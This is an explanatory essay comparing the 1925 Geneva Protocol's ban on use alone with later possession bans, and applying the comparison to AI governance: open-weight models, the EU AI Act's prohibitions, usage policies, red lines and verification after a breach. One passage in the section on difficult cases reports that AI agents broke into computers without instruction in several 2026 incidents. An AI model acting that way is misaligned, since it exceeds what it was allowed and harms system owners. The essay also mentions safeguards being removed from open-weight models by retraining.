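# Bans on use that can be checked only after a violation, from the 1925 Geneva Protocol to AI

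## The 1925 Geneva Protocol and why it left possession legal

In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, states promised one another not to use poison gas or disease as weapons of war, but they remained free to develop, make and stockpile such weapons. This is a use-only ban, which forbids an act but not having the means to commit it. A possession ban forbids developing, making or holding the means. Inspectors can check a possession ban by looking for a forbidden factory or stockpile before anyone is harmed, but a use-only ban allows a full arsenal, so the first evidence of a breach is usually the attack itself.

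Like the Protocol, some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would ban use but not possession. They would leave people free to build, hold and share open-weight AI models but forbid certain acts with them, such as designing a pathogen. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by training the program on data. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

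### The text

Delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925, at the end of a six-week League of Nations conference in Geneva on the arms trade. It entered into general force on 8 February 1928 and had 147 parties by June 2025, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a history that draws on the League's archives. The document fits on one page. Its preamble recalls that world opinion has "justly condemned" the wartime use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials or devices. In the main clause, the parties accept a prohibition on such use, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare" and agree "to be bound as between themselves". The other paragraphs deal with ratification and with persuading more states to join.

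The Protocol has no procedure for investigating a breach and no penalty for one. It therefore lacks verification, meaning procedures by which the parties to a rule find out whether the others keep it. The United Nations set up a procedure for investigating alleged use only in 1987. Without help from the treaty, a government that suspected a gas attack had to establish that one had taken place (detection) and who had committed it, with enough confidence to justify a response (attribution). Attribution may be fairly easy between two armies on a battlefield, but germs were already a harder case in 1925. Zanders recounts that saboteurs had used cultivated bacteria several times during the First World War and that most of the incidents remained unknown at the time, though the discovery of vials of pathogens in the German legation in Bucharest became widely known.

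The Protocol also did not name a court or committee to settle what it covered. This became a problem in the 1960s, when the United States used tear gas and chemical herbicides in Vietnam and argued that the treaty did not apply to them. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that international law forbade the use in war of all chemical and biological agents. The United States replied that the Assembly should not interpret treaties. Britain, which had held in 1930 that the ban covered tear gas, held in 1970 that it did not cover CS, the newer type that American forces were using. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a legal summary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, follows the dispute up to American ratification in 1975 and concludes that ratification did not settle it.

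### A promise not to use gas first

The phrase "as between themselves" made the Protocol like a contract, with each state making its promise only to the other parties. Zanders draws two consequences. First, if one party used gas against another, the victim no longer owed the violator anything under the treaty and could lawfully reply with gas of its own, since it had never promised to give up its stocks. Second, the promise protected only those who had joined, so a party could use gas on a state outside the Protocol, on a colony or on insurgents without breaking its word. The ban is now understood to go further than the 1925 text. Most lawyers regard it as customary law, which applies to every state whether or not it has signed, and since a 1989 conference in Paris governments have come to understand it as covering civil wars too.

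Many governments wanted a written right to retaliate, so they attached reservations when they ratified the Protocol. Reservations are formal statements that limit what a state accepts in a treaty. France declared in May 1926 that it was bound only towards other parties, and that it would no longer be bound towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies, failed to observe the Protocol. The words about allies widened the exception considerably. If France were at war with two allied states and only one of them used gas, the reservation would allow France to use gas against both.

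The reservations varied. The Netherlands and the United States kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons but renounced the use of biological weapons against other parties in all circumstances, while NTI lists Germany, Switzerland and Mexico among the states that entered no reservation. Together, though, the contractual wording and the reservations reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first. A government that planned to answer gas with gas needed its own supply, as well as shells and trained troops. The reservations therefore gave states a reason to keep weapons that the treaty allowed them to possess.

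Most of the states that made reservations have since withdrawn them. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a country-by-country page that the organisation stopped updating in April 2026, lists 23 that have not, including China, India, Israel, both Koreas, Syria and the United States. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 181 to none, with two abstentions, to adopt *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), which called on the remaining states to withdraw theirs. Israel and the United States were the two abstainers at the committee stage, according to UN records.

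### Washington, 1922: the experts and the politicians

Bans on possessing chemical weapons already existed before 1925. In the Treaty of Versailles, the victors of the First World War forbade Germany to make, hold or import chemical weapons, and they imposed the same terms on Hungary. They accepted no such ban themselves and continued their own gas programmes. When Britain asked the League's military advisers about gas in 1920, they answered that limits on peacetime production would not restrict its use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Zanders, in a book chapter also titled *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that these advisers had at best a minimal interest in restricting weapons.

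Much the same reasoning came up again at the Washington Naval Conference, which the United States convened in November 1921. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States took part in its arms talks and gave the subject of gas to a small group of experts, who reported on 6 January 1922. In their memorandum, which Zanders reproduces, the experts first argued that gas was so powerful against an unprepared army that no nation would dare to sign an agreement that an unscrupulous enemy might break. They added that violations would be hard to detect because many high explosives also give off poisonous gases. After the first battle, one or both sides would find men dead of gas and not know whether the enemy had fired gas shells. Either side could then use the doubt as an excuse for a heavy gas attack of its own.

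Next they considered the stages before use. They wrote that research that might discover new gases could not be "prohibited, restricted, or supervised". Manufacture was no easier to control, because several war gases had large and growing uses in peacetime. Such gases would now be called dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful applications. Some of the experts thought that laws might cap the quantities of certain gases that a country made, but most considered even that impracticable. They concluded that the only workable limit was to forbid the use of gas against cities and other large bodies of noncombatants, and that gas should remain a weapon like any other against enemy forces on land or at sea.

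The finding that nobody could supervise research or production came from a group that was hardly neutral. Zanders cites the Japanese writer Sotokichi Katsuizumi, who recalled in 1922 that its American members firmly favoured unrestricted gas warfare, so they had good reason to call control impossible. But the point about peacetime uses did not depend on their preferences, and three years later diplomats who wanted to abolish gas warfare faced the same problem.

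The American delegation overruled the experts, including its own. Its advisory committee, which President Harding had chosen to represent prominent organisations in the country, called for the abolition of chemical warfare as "abhorrent to civilization". Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, turned this opinion into a draft. The other four powers accepted it with small changes as Article V of a treaty on submarines and noxious gases, which they signed on 6 February 1922. Article V condemned all use of gas in war, against soldiers as well as civilians. It did not cover research, manufacture or stocks, so the politicians in effect rejected the experts' conclusions about use but left their conclusions about these earlier stages unchallenged.

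Root acknowledged that the treaty would not enforce the rule by itself and that governments under the stress of war might break it. He told the conference that public opinion would hold them back, because it could inflict on a violator "a punishment that means national ruin". France disliked the treaty's submarine clauses and did not ratify it, so it never entered into force and Root's prediction was never tested under it. The drafters of the Geneva Protocol adopted its wording on gas almost unchanged.

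### Geneva, 1925: from an export ban to a ban on use

The conference that produced the Protocol had met to regulate the arms trade. On 7 May 1925 Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, proposed that the convention forbid the export of poison gases intended for war. Poland at once asked for the same ban on bacteriological weapons, and Hungary asked for an exemption for means of defence against gas. The drafters left bacteriological weapons out, so in June the Polish delegate had to plead for their inclusion again, warning of epidemics that nobody could contain.

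Burton himself named the two difficulties that would cause his proposal to fail. One was distinguishing gases for war from gases for industry. The conference used lists of categories for rifles and hunting guns, but this did not work for chemicals, because armies had used the same compounds as factories and chemists kept discovering new ones. On 23 May the Americans tried a narrower text, which covered only substances "exclusively designed or intended" for operations of war. This moved the test from the substance to its purpose, an idea that later treaties would build on. It did little to help a customs officer in 1925, since a drum of chlorine looks the same whatever its buyer intends. The conference's Military Committee reported that it was "practically impossible to discriminate" between chemicals for industry or medicine and chemicals for war.

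The other difficulty was that an export ban would affect states unequally. If one of two neighbours had a large chemical industry and the other had none, the first could still make all the gas it wanted, but the second could no longer buy any. The second would have to go without a means of retaliating or build gas factories of its own. The ban would then have encouraged more countries to produce gas, contrary to the League's purpose. Brazil's delegate, Admiral de Souza e Silva, made this argument and added that a powerful state outside the convention would endanger even the producers who kept to it. Everyone had in mind the Soviet Union, which had declined to attend.

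The draft convention also raised a legal question. It let governments license exports of arms so long as international law did not prohibit their use, and the conference's lawyers could not agree on whether it prohibited the use of gas. The Washington treaty was not in force, and Versailles was a peace settlement with one defeated country, though Hungary's delegate argued that it expressed a prohibition for all its parties. On 20 May the Legal Committee returned four differing opinions.

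The delegates therefore came to think that they should have dealt with use before trade. General de Marinis of Italy argued in the Military Committee that a ban on trade mattered far less than a pledge by all states not to resort to chemical warfare, and the committee broadly agreed. It reported on 27 May that an export ban would not stop states that produced gas from using it. But it thought the delegates lacked instructions to conclude a universal ban on use, and it recommended holding a special conference soon.

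Switzerland objected to the delay. On 5 June its delegate, Colonel Lohner, urged the conference to recognise a prohibition on gas warfare immediately. Burton took up the idea and proposed that the more than forty states present draft an agreement based on Article V and leave it open for others to sign. He threatened that if the conference failed to act, President Coolidge would summon one of his own in Washington. The *Hawera Star* in New Zealand reported the threat on 8 June under the heading *Arms Conference* (1925). The delegates adopted Burton's proposal on 5 June and approved the final text on 10 June. NTI credits France with suggesting a separate protocol, but in the minutes as Zanders presents them, Switzerland and the United States made the decisive moves on 5 June, while France used its turn to ask for security guarantees.

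A ban on use avoided the problems that had wrecked the export ban. It imposed the same obligation on countries with and without a chemical industry. Nobody had to guess what a chemical in a warehouse was for, because an army that releases chlorine over a trench has made its purpose plain. But the ban did not restrict anything a country did before that moment. Many delegates saw this as provisional. Their conference had no mandate for disarmament, a general disarmament conference was already under discussion, and they expected it to take up production. In the United States, the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry opposed even this limited rule, and they lobbied so effectively that the Senate did not vote on it for almost fifty years.

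### The bans on possession that followed

The general bans on possession came 47 and 68 years after the Protocol. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical ones. Both also require states to destroy existing weapons. They deal with dual use through the general purpose criterion, which defines a weapon by the purpose for which someone holds a substance rather than by a closed list of substances. Under this rule an army may not keep chlorine to fill shells, though a waterworks may keep it to treat water. League committees had worked towards such a rule in the years after 1925, and a British draft treaty of 1933 contained an early version. Both conventions also drop the Protocol's contractual form. Each party undertakes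 "never under any circumstances" to do what they forbid, so a breach by one state does not release the others. Zanders notes that this is why most states have withdrawn their old reservations to the Protocol. He also believes that the Protocol prepared the ground for the conventions, because governments found it harder to justify spending on weapons that they had promised not to use first. That is plausible for some countries, but the effect took decades, and parties to the Protocol violated it by using gas more than once in that time.

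## What counts as a banned use of AI

An army uses poison gas when it releases the gas, and the drafters of the Geneva Protocol saw no need to define the act further. With an AI model, "use" covers two acts, which may be months apart and done by different people. The first is running the model on a task, such as designing a toxin. The second is acting on the output by making and releasing the toxin. A ban on "using AI" for chemical attacks could forbid either act or both.

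### Running a model and acting on its output

Running a model leaves traces only on computers: the request, the answer and perhaps a log. A company that runs the model on its servers may hold these records, but a user who runs an open-weight model on his own machine can delete them. Acting on the output has effects that outsiders can notice, such as poisoned patients or a water plant that stops working. Verification after a violation therefore normally starts from the harm and works back to the model.

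Linking a weapon to an AI model requires an inference, often a weak one. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent in a blood sample, but the molecule is the same whether a chemist or a model designed it. To connect it to a model, investigators need a seized computer, a company's records or a witness.

Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states have no reliable way to observe each other's computations in detail. Satellites and spies can reveal how much a country invests in computing and electricity, but not which questions its models answer. The researchers judge that rules about what data centres compute cannot be verified today, but they expect that about five years of serious work, much of it on special hardware for data centres, could change this.

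Murder, sabotage and biological attack are already illegal, whatever tools the attacker uses, so a rule against acting on a model's output would mostly repeat existing law. A prosecutor who has proved the attack may not need to prove that AI had a part in it. The new part of a ban on AI use would be the rule against running a model on a forbidden task, which is the act that outsiders find hardest to see.

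### What other treaties forbid

The treaty most similar to the Geneva Protocol is the convention on environmental modification, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1976 and states began to sign in May 1977. Its parties promise not to make "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that manipulate natural processes, for example to redirect storms or set off earthquakes. The treaty text, *Convention on the prohibition of military or any hostile use* (1976), contains no article on research, development or possession, so a government may learn how to steer a cyclone as long as it does not direct one at another party. Article III also protects peaceful use and commits the parties to exchange scientific information about it.

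A hostile use is a breach only if the technique harms another party and its effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded that "widespread" meant an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" meant a period of months or about a season, and "severe" meant serious disruption to human life or to natural and economic resources. Because these thresholds concern effects, an investigator would normally apply them to damage that has already happened.

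The convention improves on the 1925 protocol by letting a party that suspects a violation request a committee of experts. The UN Secretary-General must convene the committee within a month, and it reports on the facts without voting on them. The party can also complain to the Security Council. Even so, governments have shown little interest in the treaty. The UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* lists 78 parties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in its factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) that the parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. In 2013 fewer than ten states wanted a third. This uneventful history is poor evidence that this kind of ban works, since no army is known to be able to steer a hurricane.

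The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons also covers a step before the attack. It bans transferring the weapons as well as using them, but not making or holding them. Doswald-Beck (1996), then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, describes the negotiations in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive, and production stayed legal. Austria won support for the ban on transfer by arguing that a party might otherwise give the weapons to a state outside the protocol, which could then use them.

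Dual use caused as much trouble here as it had in 1925, because armies also use lasers to measure distances and mark targets. The United States proposed to ban only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Its delegates said this included weapons with other functions besides blinding, but the French took "specifically" to mean "exclusively". At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators wrote the American meaning into the text. A weapon's purpose is sometimes easy to establish because the seller advertises it. That spring the Chinese company Norinco had offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes as one of the laser's major applications.

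The ban on use and transfer also had some effect on production. The Pentagon announced that the US Army had received orders on 5 October, the day of the final drafting session, to stop work on a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away.

The Biological Weapons Convention has the opposite form. Article I forbids states to acquire or keep the weapons in any way, but no article expressly forbids using them. In 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to add the word "use", according to the United Nations' *Fourth Review Conference on Biological Weapons Convention Concludes* (1996). The other parties noted the proposal but instead declared, in the conference's *Final Document*, that use is "effectively prohibited under Article I". Their reading makes sense because nobody can release an agent without first acquiring it.

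### The European Union's prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that have been illegal since 2 February 2025. Among them are AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, score citizens on their social behaviour or infer emotions at work and in schools. Harneys' *The EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, says such systems may no longer be "developed, deployed, or marketed". "Developed" is too broad, because for most of these practices Article 5 forbids only placing a system on the market, putting it into service (supplying it for first use or starting to use it in-house) and using it. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, as Mobile World Live's *EU forges ahead with controversial AI laws* notes. It also exempts national security, so it would not cover a state weapons programme.

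Most of Article 5 therefore resembles the laser protocol more than the Geneva Protocol. Only the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places covers use alone, so a police force may buy such a system and keep it ready. The article also allows its use in some cases, such as the search for a missing person.

Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. They followed an outcry over such images made by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The usual gap between running the model and causing harm almost disappears in these cases, because an image can harm the person it depicts as soon as someone shares it.

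The new bans, which negotiators agreed in May, cover three kinds of conduct, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). A company may not market a system for the purpose of making such content, or market one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and the people and firms who deploy these systems may not use them to make it. The safety requirement differs most from a ban on use. It applies even to a general image generator that nobody designed for abuse, and a regulator can check compliance by testing the product, without waiting for a victim to complain.

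The politicians behind the bans deliberately targeted the technology. The Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that removing images after the harm was not nearly enough and that the Act bans the tools that make the abuse possible. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to draft the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to deal with the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

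Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the rules. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank's count cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator, fifteen months after the deadline. One day is too short to judge any law, but a ban on supply has little effect unless a regulator enforces it.

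### Usage policies, licences and red lines

Private rules come closer to the 1925 Protocol because they are worded as bans on use alone. Companies that run models on their own servers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish usage policies that forbid customers to seek help with chemical or biological weapons or with malicious hacking. The policies apply to running the model, so a customer who asks for a nerve gas recipe breaks the rules even if he never tries to make the gas, and the company can close his account. But the customer never possesses the model, so the company can also refuse the request or withdraw the model altogether.

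Open-weight licences lack that safeguard. Meta's licence for its Llama models allows almost anyone to download, alter and pass on the model, and an attached policy lists forbidden purposes, including weapons development and malicious code. If a user breaks these terms on his own computer, Meta will probably not find out unless the effects become public. It can then end his right to use the model and take him to court, but he still has his copy. This arrangement is the nearest equivalent of the Geneva Protocol among existing AI rules. Other developers list no forbidden uses, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model under the MIT licence in 2025.

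Some proposed international "red lines", limits that no country or company should cross, apply to AI systems themselves, and others apply to how people use them. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. These lines limit what a model can do, so a developer could cross them before anyone misused the model. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement restricts one use of AI but not which systems either country may build. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 and allows for limits on both what people do with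 AI and how the systems behave.

| Rule | Making or holding | Supplying | Using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Free | Free | Forbidden in war |
| Environmental modification convention | Free | Free, unless it assists a forbidden use | Forbidden if hostile and above the thresholds |
| Blinding laser protocol | Free | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden by implication |
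| AI Act, most of Article 5 | Free before marketing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI Act, live facial recognition by police | Free | Allowed, under other rules | Forbidden, with exceptions |
| Llama licence | Free | Free, on the same terms | Listed purposes forbidden |

### Four difficult cases

The first case is a request for a dangerous design that nobody builds. Something close to this happened at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina. Its researchers set an AI system to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, 2024). Some were known poisons, including the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many others would be far more toxic. A ban on running the model for such a task would cover this search, but a ban on acting on the output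 would not. Unless the broader ban took account of purpose, it would also catch researchers who want to learn how great the danger is. Outsiders know about the search because the researchers published it. Someone with worse intentions would have kept quiet, and there would have been no victims to prompt an investigation.

Ordinary coding help raises the reverse problem. A user asks a model for a program that copies the files on a network, encrypts them and sends them to a remote server. The program could be for backups or for extortion, and the request may read the same in both cases. If the program is used in an attack, the attack is a breach. Whether the request was also a banned use of AI depends on the user's intent at the time. If he wanted backups and a thief later adapted his program, he did nothing forbidden. The laser negotiators handled a similar difficulty by excluding from their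 ban any blindness that a soldier causes incidentally while using a range-finder for its normal purpose.

Attack software that someone has prepared but not launched resembles a stockpile of filled gas shells, which the Geneva Protocol allowed. Its author hasn't broken a rule against acting on the model's output while the program stays on his own machine. Planting it in someone else's network is an intrusion, even if he never triggers it. A ban on running the model would apply earlier, when he asked for the program, but it would need an exception for security staff who attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Extending the ban to possession would create another problem between states because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy. Inspectors can count a country's shells without making them useless, but listing its attack programs would probably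 make them useless as weapons.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps and can operate other software. The hardest case is an agent that breaks into a computer without being told to, as agents did in several incidents in 2026. Running the model and acting in the world are then the same event, and no person has made a forbidden request. A rule that depends on a human's hostile purpose, as the environmental convention does, would not apply.

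The negotiators of the ban on blinding lasers also argued over a version of this problem. Germany proposed to forbid *ordering* the use of lasers to blind people, and China objected that the wording would miss a soldier who blinded enemies on his own initiative. According to Doswald-Beck, they settled on a duty for states to take all feasible precautions, including training. A similar rule for AI would make whoever operates an agent responsible for confining it properly. An operator could break that rule before any break-in, so the rule would no longer be a ban on use alone.

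### Regulating uses or regulating models

Many researchers and companies think that lawmakers should restrict harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued in his newsletter *The Batch* in 2024 that safety is a property of applications, not technologies. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb, he wrote, manufacturers would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He was opposing a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because those duties did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

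Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model often lacks the information that would make a request forbidden. For example, a request for a persuasive email does not show whether the sender will attach an invoice or a virus. They therefore want most defences outside the model, such as in the software that scans incoming mail. Their argument fits the coding case very well but the toxin search less well, because a request for molecules as deadly as VX reveals more about what the user is looking for.

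Bans may also burden AI development, especially open research. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaigning organisation that supports action against sexual deepfakes, warned that the EU's new bans could go too far for open-source AI. It argued that providers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems do not explicitly facilitate such images, should not be liable if a third party misuses the systems or bypasses their safeguards. Meta made a broader complaint when it refused to join the EU's code of practice for AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the code "unworkable" and said that it imposed unnecessary burdens on open-source models. AlgorithmWatch's narrower warning carries more weight because the organisation, unlike Meta, had no obvious commercial interest in making it.

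Critics can accept all of this and still object that a rule on use works only on people who fear its consequences. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that rules below the national level, such as professional norms, fail if someone gains more from a harmful act than he loses through disapproval. They find a strong historical precedent for only one multilateral arrangement for powerful technologies with military uses, which combines norms of use with limits on who obtains the technology, as with nuclear weapons. A use-only ban gives up those limits, and for an open-weight model they can't be restored later because nobody can recall the copies.

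The motor analogy is also weak here. Someone who buys a motor still has to know how to build the bomb, but a capable model might supply that knowledge. How much it supplies is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a fake photograph, which needs no further work, and a pathogen, which needs a laboratory.

But limits on supply also have weaknesses, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Software is easy to copy and steal, and people carry it on ordinary devices. They also find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. States therefore seem unlikely to agree on a general ban on dangerous models, even if a government could impose one at home.

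The EU's requirement of reasonable safety measures is a compromise between the two positions. It lets a developer publish a general model but holds the developer responsible for foreseeable misuse. The requirement is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove many of their safeguards with further training. If regulators decide that removable safeguards are not reasonable, the rule will come close to a ban on publishing some models, but if they accept such safeguards, responsibility will again fall mainly on the user. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, and comments are due by 8 January 2027.

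## How a breach is established after the event

A state that accuses another of breaking a use-only ban may have to prove that someone used the forbidden weapon, who released it, and which authority is responsible for those people. An investigation can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Evidence of use comes from the site and the victims, and includes soil, blood, shell fragments and the symptoms that doctors recorded. A chemist can often interpret it without knowing anything about the war. To identify the attackers, investigators need to know about movements and equipment, such as which side's aircraft flew over the site at the time. Holding a government responsible requires evidence of orders, payments and chains of command, most of it in the accused government's files. Under international law, a government is responsible for its own armed forces, but for other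 groups only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not hold Serbia responsible for committing the genocide because it lacked proof that Belgrade had directed or controlled the killings.

The amount of proof needed depends on the consequences of the finding. Doctors can send masks and antidotes on a strong suspicion that someone has used gas, since a mistake would only waste some supplies. If investigators name the wrong army, other states may punish or attack people who did nothing. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict a commander, and the International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence before it upholds the gravest charges against a state. The Geneva Protocol sets no standard of proof for any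 of these findings.

### The League's plan of December 1932

Seven years after the Protocol, the League of Nations' Disarmament Conference asked a committee of specialists from ten countries how to establish a breach. The committee answered in its *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932). René Cassin, a French jurist who later helped write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, was in charge of the part on evidence.

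Like the Washington experts of 1922, the committee saw no practical way to supervise chemical factories, and it thought preparations for germ warfare equally impossible to prevent. It also considered leaving the factories unrestricted and forbidding only the intention to use their products as weapons. But it decided that nobody could deduce such an intention with certainty from large stocks, high output or government interference in production.

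The committee wanted any inquiry to be extremely fast, impartial and competent. Delay might give the attacker a decisive advantage while other states waited for proof, and the evidence would disappear. The effects of tear gas vanish at once, and some gases, such as chloropicrin, leave traces on the ground for a few hours at most. Doctors could prove the use of phosgene only by examining the victims before the signs changed or disappeared.

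An earlier committee of fourteen states, under the same chairman, had chosen a broad rule partly to make such inquiries easier. In the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (May 1932), it declined to exempt milder gases from the proposed ban. It argued that investigators would have trouble telling which gas an army had used, so a state might make a false accusation in good faith. Under a ban on all harmful gases, an investigator who finds gas injuries doesn't have to identify the compound, but must still rule out fumes from ordinary explosives, which the committee left outside the ban.

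The conference planned a Permanent Disarmament Commission to oversee its treaty, but the specialists doubted that this body could act quickly enough alone. The victim's own experts would be on the spot, but their evidence would be one-sided and could do little more than justify a complaint. The committee therefore looked for neutral people who were already nearby. Unless the Permanent Commission had representatives in place, the task would fall to the doyen of the diplomatic corps, the senior foreign diplomat in the attacked country. Its government had already accepted his credentials, so he could act without giving offence.

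The doyen would form a "commission for urgent initial investigation" from neutral military attachés, diplomats or consuls, together with technical experts from lists the Permanent Commission had drawn up in advance for each country. He would call first on neutral experts living in neighbouring states, then on foreigners living in the attacked country, and only as a last resort on that country's own chemists and doctors. One delegation thought that specialists would make the commission cumbersome. The others conceded that anyone might recognise ground soaked in mustard gas, but held that a finding made without experts would lack authority. Another delegation wanted lawyers with experience of criminal investigations. The committee agreed that they would be extremely valuable, but did not make them compulsory because the doyen could hardly fetch them from abroad at short notice.

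The complaining government would hand over the evidence it had collected, such as contaminated clothing, equipment and the bodies of victims, and give the commissioners access to any place they needed to see. They would question witnesses, examine the injured and take samples, which they could send to a neutral country for analysis. Meanwhile the Permanent Commission would notify the accused state and invite it to explain itself. It could also order an investigation on that state's territory, including its factories and laboratories. The Permanent Commission would then declare whether an army had used a prohibited weapon. The specialists left open what part the accuser and the accused would play in this declaration, because nobody had referred that question to them, although a commission that needed the consent of the accused would rarely find against anyone.

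The League of Nations committee spent about four pages on gas and incendiary weapons and less than one on bacteria. It proposed the same procedure for both, adding vets and bacteriologists for the latter, though it saw that germs would be much harder to investigate. An infection has no visible effect until the incubation period ends, by which time the people who spread it may be far away. Some deliberate attempts fail and leave no outbreak to investigate. When people fall ill, investigators have to show that someone infected them on purpose, and then that the culprits acted for a state at war. Investigators can usually prove that gas was used before they look for the attacker, but with an outbreak they may need evidence about a culprit before they can say there was an attack, and the committee offered no method for finding that evidence.

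The plan never became part of a treaty. On 30 May 1933 the conference's General Commission accepted a British text that banned the use of gas, but *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period* (1969), a memorandum on the tear gas question, records no further action at the conference.

### Yellow rain

Almost fifty years later, the United Nations had to investigate an alleged attack without any standing procedure. In the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from the highlands of Laos began to report that aircraft had sprayed a yellow substance on their villages. They said that people who touched or breathed it vomited, bled and sometimes died. The United States accused the Lao and Vietnamese armed forces of using chemical and toxin weapons against the Hmong. It also accused Vietnam of chemical attacks in Cambodia and the Soviet Union of chemical attacks in Afghanistan (Jakob, Kloth and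 Mergler, *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, 2024).

In September 1981 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced that his government had physical evidence of a toxin weapon. A leaf and stem from Cambodia contained unusually high levels of three mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce. Haig said they did not occur naturally in the region, and American officials held that the Soviet Union was behind the weapon. Their case rested on refugees' accounts, intelligence and a few laboratory results.

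Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard University, and several colleagues concluded instead that the yellow spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. The spots were largely pollen that had lost its protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it. The bees fly out of the nest in large numbers and defecate together, often too high for people below to notice them. In 1984 members of the group saw such a shower in Thailand. Other researchers found that moulds in South-East Asia produce the toxins naturally, and British and American government laboratories tested many more samples without finding the toxins.

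The UN General Assembly had ordered an inquiry in 1980, by 78 votes to 17 with 36 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against it. The Secretary-General intended to send experts to Laos, Cambodia, Vietnam and Afghanistan, but none of the accused governments would cooperate. The team therefore never examined the site of an alleged attack and relied largely on refugees and others in neighbouring countries. In December 1982 the experts reported signs of the possible use of a toxic chemical in some instances, but could not determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons. According to Jakob and colleagues, independent experts later concluded that the incidents probably had a natural cause.

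Bee droppings explain the yellow spots well, but not every illness that the refugees described, and no study of droppings can prove that aircraft never sprayed anything. The United States never withdrew its accusation. Its officials had blamed a government before anyone had established that there was a weapon. To find out whether there was one, an investigator would have had to reach the right village within days and collect leaves both there and in a place where nobody had reported an attack.

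### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

In 1982 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to list experts and laboratories and to write procedures for future cases. The Soviet bloc again voted against the resolution. Support widened after UN experts confirmed gas attacks on Iran, and on 30 November 1987 the Assembly established the Secretary-General's Mechanism without a vote. The Security Council encouraged such investigations in August 1988, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*. Six experts, including a Soviet general and an American government scientist, wrote the guidelines, which were published in the UN's *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989). The Assembly endorsed them in 1990.

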